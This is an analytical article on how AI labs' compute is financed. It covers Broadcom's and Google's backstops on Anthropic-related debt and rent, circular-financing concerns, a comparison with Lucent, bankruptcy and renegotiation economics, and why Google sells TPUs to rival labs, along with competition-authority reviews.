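| $21bn | $18bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| $19bn | $18bn | Nothing | $1.7bn |
| $12bn | $12bn | $6bn | $2.7bn |
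| $5bn | $5bn | $13bn | $2.7bn |

The vehicle's shareholders lose their money first. The B lenders take the next $2.7 billion of losses, and Broadcom takes the rest.

Investors accepted 5.75% on A2 but wanted 8.5% on B. If Broadcom's backstop explained the whole 2.75-point gap, it would save $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. But A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders, so they would have accepted less than 8.5% even without the backstop. If they had wanted 7%, for example, the backstop would be worth 1.25 points, or $300 million a year. Epoch AI therefore treats the 2.75 points as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth to investors.

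That limit is less certain for the deal as a whole. Investors supplied only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing. They might have demanded much more than 8.5% to supply another $30 billion, or refused to supply it at all. In that case, the backstop was worth more to Anthropic than the gap in rates suggests.

Broadcom wants to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. If every gigawatt needed the same support, Broadcom would be supporting up to about $580 billion of debt. SiliconANGLE reports that chief executive Hock Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to double to $115 billion over a year, so the debt could be about ten times current AI revenue.

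Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to hold back the growth of compute soon, partly because lenders will grow more comfortable once they have seen labs pay on time. Nishball and colleagues are more worried. They forecast more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029 and point out that strong companies can't back trillions of dollars of it. For both to be right, lenders would have to rely on the labs themselves, as they did for 13% of the first TPU deal.

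Nvidia has a different arrangement for neoclouds and charges for its support. It typically promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at set prices for six years if nobody else wants them. In Nishball and colleagues' example, the set price is $3.68 an hour in the first year. If the neocloud finds a customer who pays $6.75, it gives Nvidia 40% of the extra $3.07 and keeps $5.52. If it finds no customers, Nvidia's rent is enough to repay the lenders, but the neocloud's owners earn nothing or lose a little.

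### Google's promise to pay the rent

The buildings for the TPUs have separate owners and lenders. Five groups of project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, where Fluidstack will house Anthropic's systems.

The developer TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion to build 378 megawatts at one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to the project companies, and the project companies repay the lenders. The lease runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in exchange for this backing.

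The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 debt that Broadcom backs. Google's promise takes effect only when each lease starts, so lenders still depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI suggests that this risk and the conditions on Google's promise explain the higher rate. Lake Mariner has no comparable debt without Google's backing, so outsiders can't tell how much Google's support saved.

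If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack probably couldn't pay the rent for long, and the loss would pass to Google. The harm to Google would depend on why Anthropic had stopped paying. Google might be glad to have 378 megawatts of finished data centre while power is scarce, but if demand for AI had collapsed, it would have to pay for the building when it already had too much capacity of its own.

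### What Google's totals cover

Google has made many promises like this one. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that they covered up to $6.5 billion of rent in September 2025 and $44 billion by mid-2026, and describes them as Google's way of selling TPUs in competition with Nvidia. Rijo found $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for September 2026 in Alphabet's quarterly filing. That last figure covers much more than rent, so it does not show that rent guarantees rose fifteenfold in a year.

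| End of month | Signed rent backstops | Guarantees mainly for power equipment | Rent backstops promised but not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.5bn | – | – |
| December 2025 | $16.9bn | $5.7bn | – |
| June 2026 | $43.8bn | $7.6bn | – |
| September 2026 | $48.0bn | $22.8bn | $27.7bn |

Signed rent backstops are the only series with figures for all four dates. They grew about sevenfold in a year but only 10% in the latest quarter. The September 2026 breakdown comes from *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026), the June figures from Alphabet's second-quarter filing (2026), and the $5.7 billion from the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its 2025 accounts.

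The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元* that the $98.5 billion total was about $23 billion higher than three months earlier. The total therefore grew by about 30% in the quarter, from a comparable June figure of about $75 billion. Comparing $98.5 billion with $44 billion would wrongly suggest that the total had more than doubled. The newspaper also lists possible buy-backs of AI chip systems from customers among these promises. Sean gives no separate amount for them, so they may be a small part of the $22.8 billion.

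These are all maximum amounts. Alphabet would have to pay the full $48.0 billion only if every tenant failed at once and it could neither use nor sublet any of the space. At the end of June, it valued its obligation at $815 million, or 1.9% of the $43.8 billion of rent it was then backing, up from 0.4% in December. The valuation depends on Alphabet's estimate of how likely the tenants are to default, and many of them are young companies with little financial history.

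Alphabet's purchase commitments are much larger, at $924.4 billion, and firmer, because Alphabet owes this money even if every tenant pays its rent. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for equipment that hasn't arrived yet, and it stays off the balance sheet until delivery (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*).

The June filing listed $707.0 billion of commitments on contracts with more than a year to run, mostly for production capacity and components through 2030. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of $811 billion for the same date, including other obligations. The commitments therefore grew by between 14% and 31% in three months, depending on which total is comparable with the earlier figure.

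The $924.4 billion exceeds Alphabet's whole backlog by over $350 billion. Google needs much of the equipment for its own products, so the two numbers don't have to match. But if Anthropic cancelled its orders, Google would still have to buy the components, which in a glut could cost it more than the rent backstops.

Bond investors reacted only mildly to the third-quarter results. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt against default rose by up to $5,300, to $84,000, according to 信報財經新聞. Insuring Broadcom's and Meta's debt also became more expensive.

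### Owning part of the customer

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also own shares in the labs they supply. Amazon's accounts show that it had bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes by the end of 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon also had an option to invest $5 billion more, and had agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity. Google can buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

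These stakes have brought suppliers large gains, but they also concentrate the risk. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose both a customer and an investment, and might also have to pay Fluidstack's rent.

Critics call such deals circular financing because a supplier gives a customer money that comes back as sales. techstock01, in *Broadcom*, calls the TPU deal circular and compares it with Nvidia's support for CoreWeave, while noting that Apollo and Blackstone provide the loans. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, call the backstop risky.

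Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip company reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion. It has got its $10 billion back, so it is out only the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, and it owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. The profit was real if the shares hold their value, but if the lab fails, the company writes off the $10 billion and has a net loss of $2.5 billion over the whole period. During a shortage the true cost is higher, because the company could have sold the same chips to a customer paying with its own money.

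Broadcom replies that it is solving a timing problem. Its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the company was helping the two leading labs to "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and the large investments they have to make first. Tan said it made "economic sense" for Broadcom to invest in them.

This defence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's sales already cover its compute bill, so it doesn't need its suppliers' money to pay for the compute it uses now, though it may need that money to meet its future commitments. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs.

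Little of OpenAI's revenue seems to be circular. Only about 9% of its 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Most of the circularity is in its spending, where money from investors such as Microsoft and Nvidia helps pay for Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips.

Outside lenders have no chips to sell, so their lending is some independent evidence of Anthropic's ability to pay. But Broadcom backed most of the money in the TPU deal, so that lending reflects trust in Broadcom more than trust in Anthropic. The $4.5 billion of B debt is better evidence of the lenders' view of Anthropic.

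### The Lucent comparison

Around 2000, telecom equipment makers also helped their customers pay for equipment. Lucent, one of the largest, had by then promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to 24% of its $33.8 billion annual revenue. Many of these customers were new phone and internet companies building networks before they had enough subscribers to pay for them.

In 1998, the telecom equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to WinStar, a wireless broadband company that went bankrupt in April 2001. A court later made Lucent return $188 million it had received from WinStar shortly before the bankruptcy, partly because Lucent had pressed WinStar to buy equipment it did not yet need. A supplier that controls its customer too closely can therefore have to give back money it has already collected.

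Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad customer debts in its 2001 financial year. Its revenue fell by $12.5 billion that year, to $21.3 billion, and then to $12.3 billion the next year. The collapse in orders did far more damage than the unpaid loans, and Lucent would have suffered much of that collapse even if it had never lent to anyone.

Alphabet's $98.5 billion of promises equals about 21% of its annualized second-quarter revenue, close to Lucent's 24%. But Alphabet could cover them with about seven months of operating profit, most of which comes from advertising and other services outside its cloud business.

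Broadcom looks more like Lucent. Its $29 billion backstop equals about half of its annual AI revenue, and it has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent. But Broadcom also earns revenue from other products, and the two exposures are unlikely to peak at the same time.

The labs differ from the telecom borrowers of 2000 mainly in their customers. Anthropic already earns enough from its users to pay for its current compute, whereas few of Lucent's struggling borrowers earned enough to pay for their networks. OpenAI is closer to those borrowers, although it has far more paying users than they did. A lender to the labs is worse off in one respect, because accelerators lose much of their value within a few years, while fibre laid in 2000 would still be usable if demand took years to recover.

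### Renegotiation

A struggling customer will probably ask for better terms before it stops paying. Take-or-pay gives the supplier a legal claim to the full amount, but the supplier may not want to enforce it. MZ recalls that Microsoft could bill a customer for any shortfall at the end of the term, but both sides expected to use the shortfall as leverage when negotiating the next contract.

Since the quarter that ended in December 2025, Microsoft has said in its accounts that estimating its backlog can involve judgments about "potential renegotiation of commitments". MZ found no such wording in earlier filings and reads it as a sign that the backlog is less secure than it looks. The timing supports this reading, since OpenAI's $250 billion commitment entered the backlog in the same quarter. But the phrase doesn't show that OpenAI had asked for a reduction, and accountants add cautious wording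 for many reasons. Microsoft and OpenAI did renegotiate other terms in April 2026, so neither treats their agreement as fixed.

The $35 billion gigawatt shows why a supplier might agree to a cut. Suppose its customer runs short of money two years into a five-year contract and still owes $11.9 billion a year, or $35.7 billion in total. The market rent has fallen to $7 billion a year. If the supplier ends the contract and takes six months to find a new customer, it collects $17.5 billion from that customer over the remaining two and a half years. It can claim the other $18.2 billion from the old customer, but if that company is bankrupt and pays 20 cents on the dollar, the supplier receives only $3.6 billion of the claim.

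Ending the contract would thus bring in about $21.1 billion, or $7.0 billion for each of the three years, so the supplier is better off accepting any offer above $7.0 billion a year. It should accept $8 billion a year, for example, even though it would receive $11.7 billion less than it was due under the contract.

The same contract would be easy to enforce in a shortage. If the market rent had risen to $14 billion, the supplier could replace the customer, lose six months of rent and still collect $35 billion. Take-or-pay is most valuable when rents have fallen, which is also when the customer is most likely to be unable to pay.

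A customer can get out of some commitments without renegotiating them. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, $213.8 billion comes with cancellation rights or depends on conditions that haven't yet been met, EconoTimes reports. About three quarters of the total has no such exit, at least while Anthropic can pay.

### What happens after a default

If the customer goes bankrupt, US law lets it choose which unfinished contracts to keep. It will want to keep those priced below the market, which requires paying what it owes on them, and reject those priced above it. A supplier whose contract it rejects has a claim for damages, but usually has to share whatever is left with the other unsecured creditors.

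Landlords have even less protection. The US bankruptcy code limits their claim for future rent to one year or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, and never more than three years. If Fluidstack went bankrupt at the start of its ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, the landlord could claim only a year and a half of future rent. The limit generally doesn't protect a guarantor that is still solvent, which helps explain why lenders financing these buildings want Google's guarantee so much.

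A replacement customer would want both the racks and the building. Under the TPU deal, Broadcom decides whether to take over the equipment lease or have the racks sold, while Google can take over the building lease at a site like Lake Mariner. The two companies would have to cooperate, because racks earn nothing without power and take time to move. Google is also the most obvious new user of both. Few other companies know how to run TPUs, so Google might be able to buy the racks cheaply at Broadcom's expense.

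Resale prices would fall further if many accelerators reached the market at once. Suppose the customer's failure adds 15% to the capacity available for rent, and each 1% cut in rent attracts 0.5% more demand. Rents would have to fall by about 30% to fill all the machines. If a gigawatt had been earning $9 billion a year with running costs of $3.1 billion, the cash left for its owner would drop from $5.9 billion to $3.2 billion, or by 46%, because running costs don't fall with the rent. The resale price would fall by about the same percentage as the cash.

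If racks worth $19 billion in the TPU deal sold for 46% less, they would bring in about $10 billion, and Broadcom would owe the A lenders about $8 billion instead of nothing. Google would bear the fall in price where it has promised to buy systems back from a customer.

The size of the glut depends on why the lab failed. If a rival had taken its customers, the rival would need more compute and might rent the same machines. Suppliers would then lose a few months of rent and some money on moving. If customers were using less AI, or open models had made it much cheaper to run, other labs would be giving up capacity too. Lenders and guarantors would be most exposed in this second case, because all their commitments would come due at once.

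### What research on concentrated customers suggests

Despite these risks, relying on a few large customers can benefit a supplier. In *Customer-Base Concentration*, Patatoukas (2012) studied American companies that had disclosed their major customers. He measured concentration by squaring each major customer's share of sales and adding the squares, so a company with two customers at 30% each scores 0.18 and one with a single customer at 60% scores 0.36.

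He found that companies with higher scores tended to earn higher returns on their assets and equity. They spent less on selling and administration per dollar of sales and used their assets more efficiently. Compute suppliers could see both benefits, since one contract with Anthropic can fill a gigawatt of capacity that would otherwise take thousands of smaller sales to fill.

Other researchers found that investors and banks charge suppliers for the risk. In *Customer Concentration Risk and the Cost of Equity Capital*, Dhaliwal, Judd, Serfling and colleagues (2016) found that shareholders required higher returns from suppliers that relied on a few large customers. The effect was stronger where a supplier was more likely to lose a major customer, or would suffer more if it did. In *Customer Concentration and Loan Contract Terms*, Campello and Gao (2017) found that banks charged such suppliers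 higher interest, lent to them for shorter periods and placed more restrictions on the loans. These effects were larger when the customers were in financial trouble, and when the supplier had made investments that suited only those customers.

These results are compatible, because a supplier that depends on a few large customers can earn more in normal years and still be a riskier investment. The studies can't prove that this dependence caused either effect, since large customers may prefer suppliers that were already efficient.

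The findings on profit are harder to apply to compute suppliers. Patatoukas measured shares of current sales, while the labs make up a much larger share of the suppliers' backlogs than of their revenue. Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2016) found that customer concentration goes with lower profits early in a relationship and higher profits later, and most large compute contracts are very new. CoreWeave's thin margins fit that pattern, though its rapid growth would also explain them.

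The findings on loans seem to carry over better, if one considers who the customer is. Relying on one customer made CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan much cheaper than its unsecured bonds, because lenders trusted Meta more than CoreWeave. Oracle is in nearly the opposite position. It is building expensive capacity for OpenAI, which has heavy losses, so it has the features Campello and Gao associate with the most expensive borrowing.

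## Why would a company with its own models supply its rivals?

Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it for customers. Oracle and CoreWeave don't face this conflict because they have no frontier models whose business a customer could hurt. Google has to consider whether it earns more from each TPU it supplies than it loses on Gemini as a result.

### A rule for spare capacity

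Consider a supplier with idle machines. Selling a unit of capacity to a rival pays if:

m + s × r > d × g

- m is the seller's margin on the sale.
- s is the share of the rival that the seller owns.
- r is the profit the rival earns with the unit.
- g is the profit the seller's own model would earn on the same amount of business.
- d is the share of that business that would otherwise have come to the seller, which economists call the diversion ratio.

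Suppose the margin is 3, the seller owns 14% of the rival, and both the rival and the seller's own model would earn 6 per unit. These numbers are illustrative, though a 14% stake is close to the 15% cap on Google's holding in Anthropic. The sale brings in 3 plus 14% of 6, or 3.84. That is 64% of 6, so selling is worthwhile unless more than 64% of the rival's business would otherwise go to the seller.

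Gemini would probably win less than that if Claude disappeared. OpenAI is at least as close a substitute for many customers, and Spellbook, the contract-review company, moved work from Claude to OpenAI. Google also loses less when customers use Claude through its own cloud. Haranas quotes Kurian as saying that customers who build agents also buy computing, storage and databases, and they need those whichever model they choose.

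Selling capacity to a rival also reduces what Google gains by competing with it. If Google loses a sale worth 3.84 for every unit of business that Gemini takes from Claude, each unit is worth 2.16 to Google instead of 6. In *On Vertical Mergers and Their Competitive Effects* (2001), Yongmin Chen made the general point that a company has less reason to undercut a rival it supplies.

### Why refusing often fails

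The rule so far assumes that the rival can't get the capacity anywhere else. If it can, a supplier that refuses to sell loses the whole margin but takes away only part of the rival's business. The table repeats the example for a rival that can replace some of the capacity at the same price.

| Share of the capacity the rival can replace | Selling pays unless the diversion ratio is above |
|---|---|
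| None | 64% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 40% | 97% |
| 50% | Selling always pays |

Google can't keep a well-funded lab from the frontier by withholding TPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium and Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs. OpenAI hadn't deployed any TPUs by November 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, and it still had one of the best models in the world a year later.

Refusing to supply a rival might still slow it down. In a shortage, Anthropic couldn't replace several gigawatts within a few months, and it already pays a large premium for short-term compute. Economists call it foreclosure when a company refuses to supply a rival, or charges it more, to protect its own product. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from this even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs has to charge more.

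Economists at the University of Chicago had argued that a company which alone controls an input gains nothing more by shutting out a buyer, because it can collect its full profit through the input's price. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop, replied with a case involving two suppliers. If one stops selling to a rival, the other faces no competition for the rival's orders and raises its price. David Reiffen objected in 1992 that the first supplier would then be tempted to come back and undercut the second. That objection fits accelerators fairly well. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, and if Amazon then raised its prices, Google would be giving up an even more profitable sale.

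Foreclosure, or refusing to supply rivals, does happen when the input has no substitute. In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (2018), Gregory Crawford, Robin Lee, Michael Whinston and Ali Yurukoglu studied American cable companies that owned regional sports channels. Regulators generally made the owners share these channels with competitors, but a loophole exempted some channels. Cable companies in Philadelphia and San Diego used it to keep local teams' games from satellite competitors. Those games had no substitute for local fans, whereas Anthropic can run Claude on another chip.

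### When every machine is busy

Google has had no idle machines in 2026, so each unit of capacity it sells is one that its own researchers and products can't use.

In the example, the seller still earns 3.84 by selling. If its own model has customers waiting, it earns 6 by keeping the unit, so at the old price it should keep it. The diversion ratio no longer matters, because a seller whose machines are all full has no room for the customers it might win from the rival. A seller that refuses for this reason has a more profitable use for the machine and isn't foreclosing anyone.

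The two companies can still agree on a higher price. The sale produces a total profit of 9, with 3 going to the seller and 6 to the rival, while the seller would earn only 6 by keeping the unit. If the price rises by 2.5, the seller's margin is 5.5 and the rival keeps 3.5. Including its 14% share of the rival's profit, the seller is then about as well off as if it had kept the unit. At any higher price it prefers to sell, and the rival will keep buying as long as it still makes a profit and has no cheaper offer.

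William Baumol and Robert Willig developed this idea for owners of railway tracks and telephone networks that competitors need to use. Under their rule, the owner charges a competitor the direct cost of providing access plus the profit the owner gives up by doing so. A competitor will pay that price only if it can earn more from the track or network than the owner can, so the asset goes to whichever company makes better use of it.

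Critics of the rule point out that the profit given up may be a monopoly profit, which the rule would protect. New Zealand's main telephone company wanted to use the rule to set its charges to a new competitor, and in 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that this didn't break competition law. The objection is weaker for Google, since Gemini has several strong competitors.

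The difficulty for Google is mostly practical. It knows what Anthropic will pay for a TPU and can estimate what the same TPU would earn by serving Gemini customers. But it can only guess what the TPU is worth to a researcher whose idea may or may not lead to a better model in two years.

### The queue for TPUs inside Google

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Google's AI researchers were struggling to get enough computing power for their projects. The full account, *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (The Star, 2026), relies largely on people who had left the company. One of them, Andrew Dai, noticed in the summer of 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that Google wouldn't provide enough compute to work on the problem, and left to found Elorian, a visual reasoning start-up.

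Anna Goldie, a researcher, said Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, and says the start-up has found about as much compute as Google had offered. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that inside Google "every TPU has three suitors", and that an experimental project is in a weak position when competing with a paying customer.

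These accounts credibly describe what it was like to ask for compute, but they are weaker evidence that outside sales caused the shortage. Several of the people quoted now run start-ups and have a reason to present leaving as the better choice. Some of the events they describe also predate the large TPU deals. Dai says that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because a large training run needed the machines, and some people abandoned their work. He also says the pool for individual researchers shrinks whenever Google trains a large model. Gemini training may therefore often have limited researchers' access to TPUs more than outside sales did.

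The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* goes further and treats the deals with Anthropic and Meta as the cause of the queue. That may be becoming more accurate as those deals grow. CNBC heard similar complaints in August. Citing CNBC's source, The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* reports that Google divides its capacity among research, products and cloud customers years in advance, but that its priorities can shift with little notice. This helps explain the complaints, because researchers, unlike cloud customers, have no contract to enforce when that happens.

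Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai told investors in April that planning starts with what Google DeepMind needs to develop and train frontier models. Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and the cloud. Pichai added that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if Google had been able to meet demand, according to Alphabet's transcript.

On the July call, according to AllMind's transcript, Pichai said that within the cloud's share, Google gives priority to running its own models and services for business customers. For customers who want bare infrastructure, Google increasingly looks for ways to put TPUs in other companies' buildings. This saves Google's own power and space for Gemini, but it doesn't save chips.

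Google also planned to rent more capacity from other companies while it built its own. Pichai defended this as a way to support very large cloud customers. He argued that a six-month rental might be expensive, but Google would recover the cost over a contract lasting several years. Ashkenazi warned that the rentals would reduce the cloud's margins in the short term. Google was willing to pay high prices for rented capacity to avoid turning away a large customer, while some of its own researchers were waiting for TPUs.

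The researchers' complaints don't necessarily contradict Pichai. Google can give the next Gemini model priority and still leave little compute for researchers on other projects. But Alphabet doesn't publish how it divides its TPUs, so outsiders can't check how much compute that model gets.

Microsoft has described a similar choice between renting out its GPUs and using them itself. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Hood said Microsoft first supplies its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and its research teams, and Azure's customers get the remainder. Microsoft therefore gave up some immediate cloud revenue in the hope that its own products would earn more over time.

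### The case for selling

Google has a fixed number of TPUs to divide in the short run, but over several years it can order more because it has outside customers. Ashkenazi said in March 2026 that Alphabet adds up internal and cloud-customer demand before deciding how much to invest. If Anthropic hadn't ordered TPUs, Google would have built fewer, so its own researchers might not have received all the chips that went to Anthropic.

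Pichai also argues that selling TPUs gives Google economies of scale, which help pay for the next generation of chips. Spreading the design cost is probably only a small part of that benefit. Industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced chip at half a billion dollars, which is $500 per chip if Google makes a million and $250 if it makes two million. SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's first purchase at $25,000 per chip, so doubling production would save about 1% of that price. Google may gain more from being a larger customer of Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers, particularly when memory is scarce, but outsiders can't measure that.

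Selling also protects Google if Gemini falls behind. Suppose next year's model has a 50% chance of earning 6 per unit and otherwise earns nothing. Keeping the unit is then worth 3 on average, less than the 3.84 from selling it. Google gets most of that 3.84 whichever lab wins, as long as Anthropic can pay.

Some investors doubt that Google needs the best model. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that Dan Niles, a Google shareholder, says today's models are good enough for 90% of the work. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, argues that having the best model is almost a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because it also has the chips, the cloud and the products.

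This is more convincing for Search, where Google already has the users, than for coding agents, where customers switch quickly to a better model.

### The case against

The critics' best case comes from an August 2026 SemiAnalysis study, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic through direct sales. That excludes hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents from Google, and many more that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta.

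If 20% of the new TPUs go to Anthropic in this way, keeping them would give Google 25% more TPUs for itself and its cloud. Google would need buildings and power for them, which it avoids by selling them. But with chips so scarce, it could probably have found a use for at least some of them.

Kan and colleagues object even more to the length of the contracts. They think a lab can safely rent out capacity it doesn't need yet, as long as it can take the machines back for its researchers. SpaceX kept that option with the 90-day exit in its Anthropic contract. Google has sold some of its TPUs outright and committed others for years, so it can't recall them if Gemini suddenly needs more.

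The illustrative rule leaves out this cost. A rival that trains a better model this year also gains customers, revenue and researchers, which help it build the next one. Google's share of Anthropic's profit, about 14%, would make up for only a small part of what Google lost if Anthropic gained such a lead.

Google may also lose people. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August after 27 years and took three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Kan and colleagues describe a pattern in which researchers leave Google, raise billions from investors including Google's venture fund, and spend the money renting GPUs in Google's cloud. Google gets some of its money back this way, but it probably loses the models they would have built.

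Kurian says Google is a "platform company" and so naturally supplies businesses that also compete with it. Kan and colleagues take this as a sign that Google lacks conviction about frontier AI. Google could equally think that several labs will succeed and want to earn something from each.

### What happened to Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini 3 was arguably the best model in the world in November 2025. By August 2026, Google had fallen behind Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's index. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and Kan and colleagues report that Google quietly cancelled it. They put Google's chance of having the best model again at zero.

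Google had the top model again less than twelve weeks later. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the first Gemini 4 model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked that model's successor first overall, but second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent.

Google had lost the lead by 18 November, when its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored about the same as the best Claude models on coding agents and cost roughly half as much per task. Google did better in users' votes. In Arena's blind comparisons for the week to 15 November, Carbon and Argon were effectively tied for first place, though Claude models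 took five of the top eight places, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

Google therefore supplied Anthropic on a very large scale and still produced a leading model, which rules out the strongest version of the critics' claim. The sales may still have weakened or delayed Gemini 4, because nobody knows how good it would have been, or how much earlier it would have arrived, with more TPUs.

The slump in the first half of the year is equally hard to blame on the sales. Three DeepMind engineers attribute the delays to Google's failure to give coding enough priority (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One of them dates the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was concentrating on Search and on beating OpenAI's chatbot. Employees also described burnout and said rivals were hiring aggressively. Pichai's explanation in July was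 that competing at the frontier would require a larger base model, which Google was then training.

Claude's success is also poor evidence that Google strengthened a competitor by supplying it with TPUs. Anthropic might have achieved the same results with more Trainium and Nvidia capacity, at a higher cost. Most of the TPU systems that Google has sold won't arrive until 2027, too late to affect the models of 2026.

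### TSMC and Samsung

A supplier can avoid this conflict by not competing with its customers, as TSMC has done in chipmaking. Morris Chang founded the company in 1987 to make other companies' chips and sell none of its own. Chip designers have to give their manufacturer detailed plans and rely on it for years, which was a worry when many of the alternatives were large chip companies with competing products. TSMC's promise removed that worry, and by 2025 the company had around 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue.

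By promising not to compete with its customers, TSMC gives up the profit it could make from selling its own version of a successful chip. Its gross margin in 2025 was about 60%, well below that of Nvidia, which depends on TSMC's factories. TSMC's success also owes a great deal to its technology, so it doesn't prove that customers will always prefer a neutral supplier.

Samsung made the main processor for every iPhone from the first in 2007 to the models of 2013, while its own Galaxy phones became the iPhone's biggest competitor. Apple sued Samsung in 2011 for copying the iPhone but kept buying its chips, because no other manufacturer was ready to make them in such numbers. TSMC made most of the iPhone processors for 2014, shared the work with Samsung in 2015, and has made all the new ones since 2016.

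Apple kept buying some parts from Samsung. It began using Samsung's OLED screens in the iPhone X in 2017, when no one else could make enough of them. The rivalry seems to have mattered most where Apple had a good alternative. But TSMC's manufacturing was also improving, so Apple might have moved its processors there even if Samsung had never sold a phone.

Google is in much the same position as Samsung was. Anthropic has other suppliers, and if TPUs lose their cost advantage, Anthropic has more reason to leave Google than to leave a supplier that doesn't compete with it. Google could avoid competing with its customers, as TSMC does, only by giving up Gemini, which supports Search and most of Google's other products.

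Customers would find it harder to trust a supplier that promises to treat them fairly while competing with them than one that promises not to compete at all. Anyone can see whether TSMC sells chips of its own design, but a lab can't easily see whether Google keeps its best TPUs for Gemini. Anthropic therefore has to rely on contracts that fix what Google delivers and when.

### What competition authorities have found

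Regulators have examined these partnerships since 2023, and none has blocked one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the investments amounted to mergers. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify. In November it found that Google's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify either, because Google hadn't gained material influence, the lowest level of control that counts as a merger under British law. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but hadn't gone on to gain control of it, so the CMA had no power to investigate further.

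These decisions settled whether the CMA could review the deals as mergers. They didn't settle whether the suppliers treat the labs fairly.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), found that the cloud companies had received shares in the labs' profits or revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit whom the labs could work with. The labs had to spend a large part of the money invested in them on their investors' clouds.

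The staff said the partnerships could do harm by leaving other developers short of computing power and skilled engineers, making it more expensive for the labs to change clouds, and giving the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, and some of the report's evidence is now out of date. For example, Microsoft was still OpenAI's main cloud provider at the time, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon.

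The concern about information applies directly to Google. A supplier that plans several gigawatts of capacity for a lab learns roughly how much compute the lab expects to use and when, which would help it guess the date and size of the lab's next model. The staff described this risk but didn't show that a cloud company had used such information against a lab.

After a court ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would hurt its ability to raise money and compete. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing possible unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

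American law also generally allows Google to refuse to supply a competitor. The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Aspen Skiing* decision, which involved a dominant ski operator that ended a profitable arrangement with its smaller rival. It is hard to call Google dominant in accelerators while Nvidia sells far more of them, so Google probably doesn't supply Anthropic out of fear of the law.

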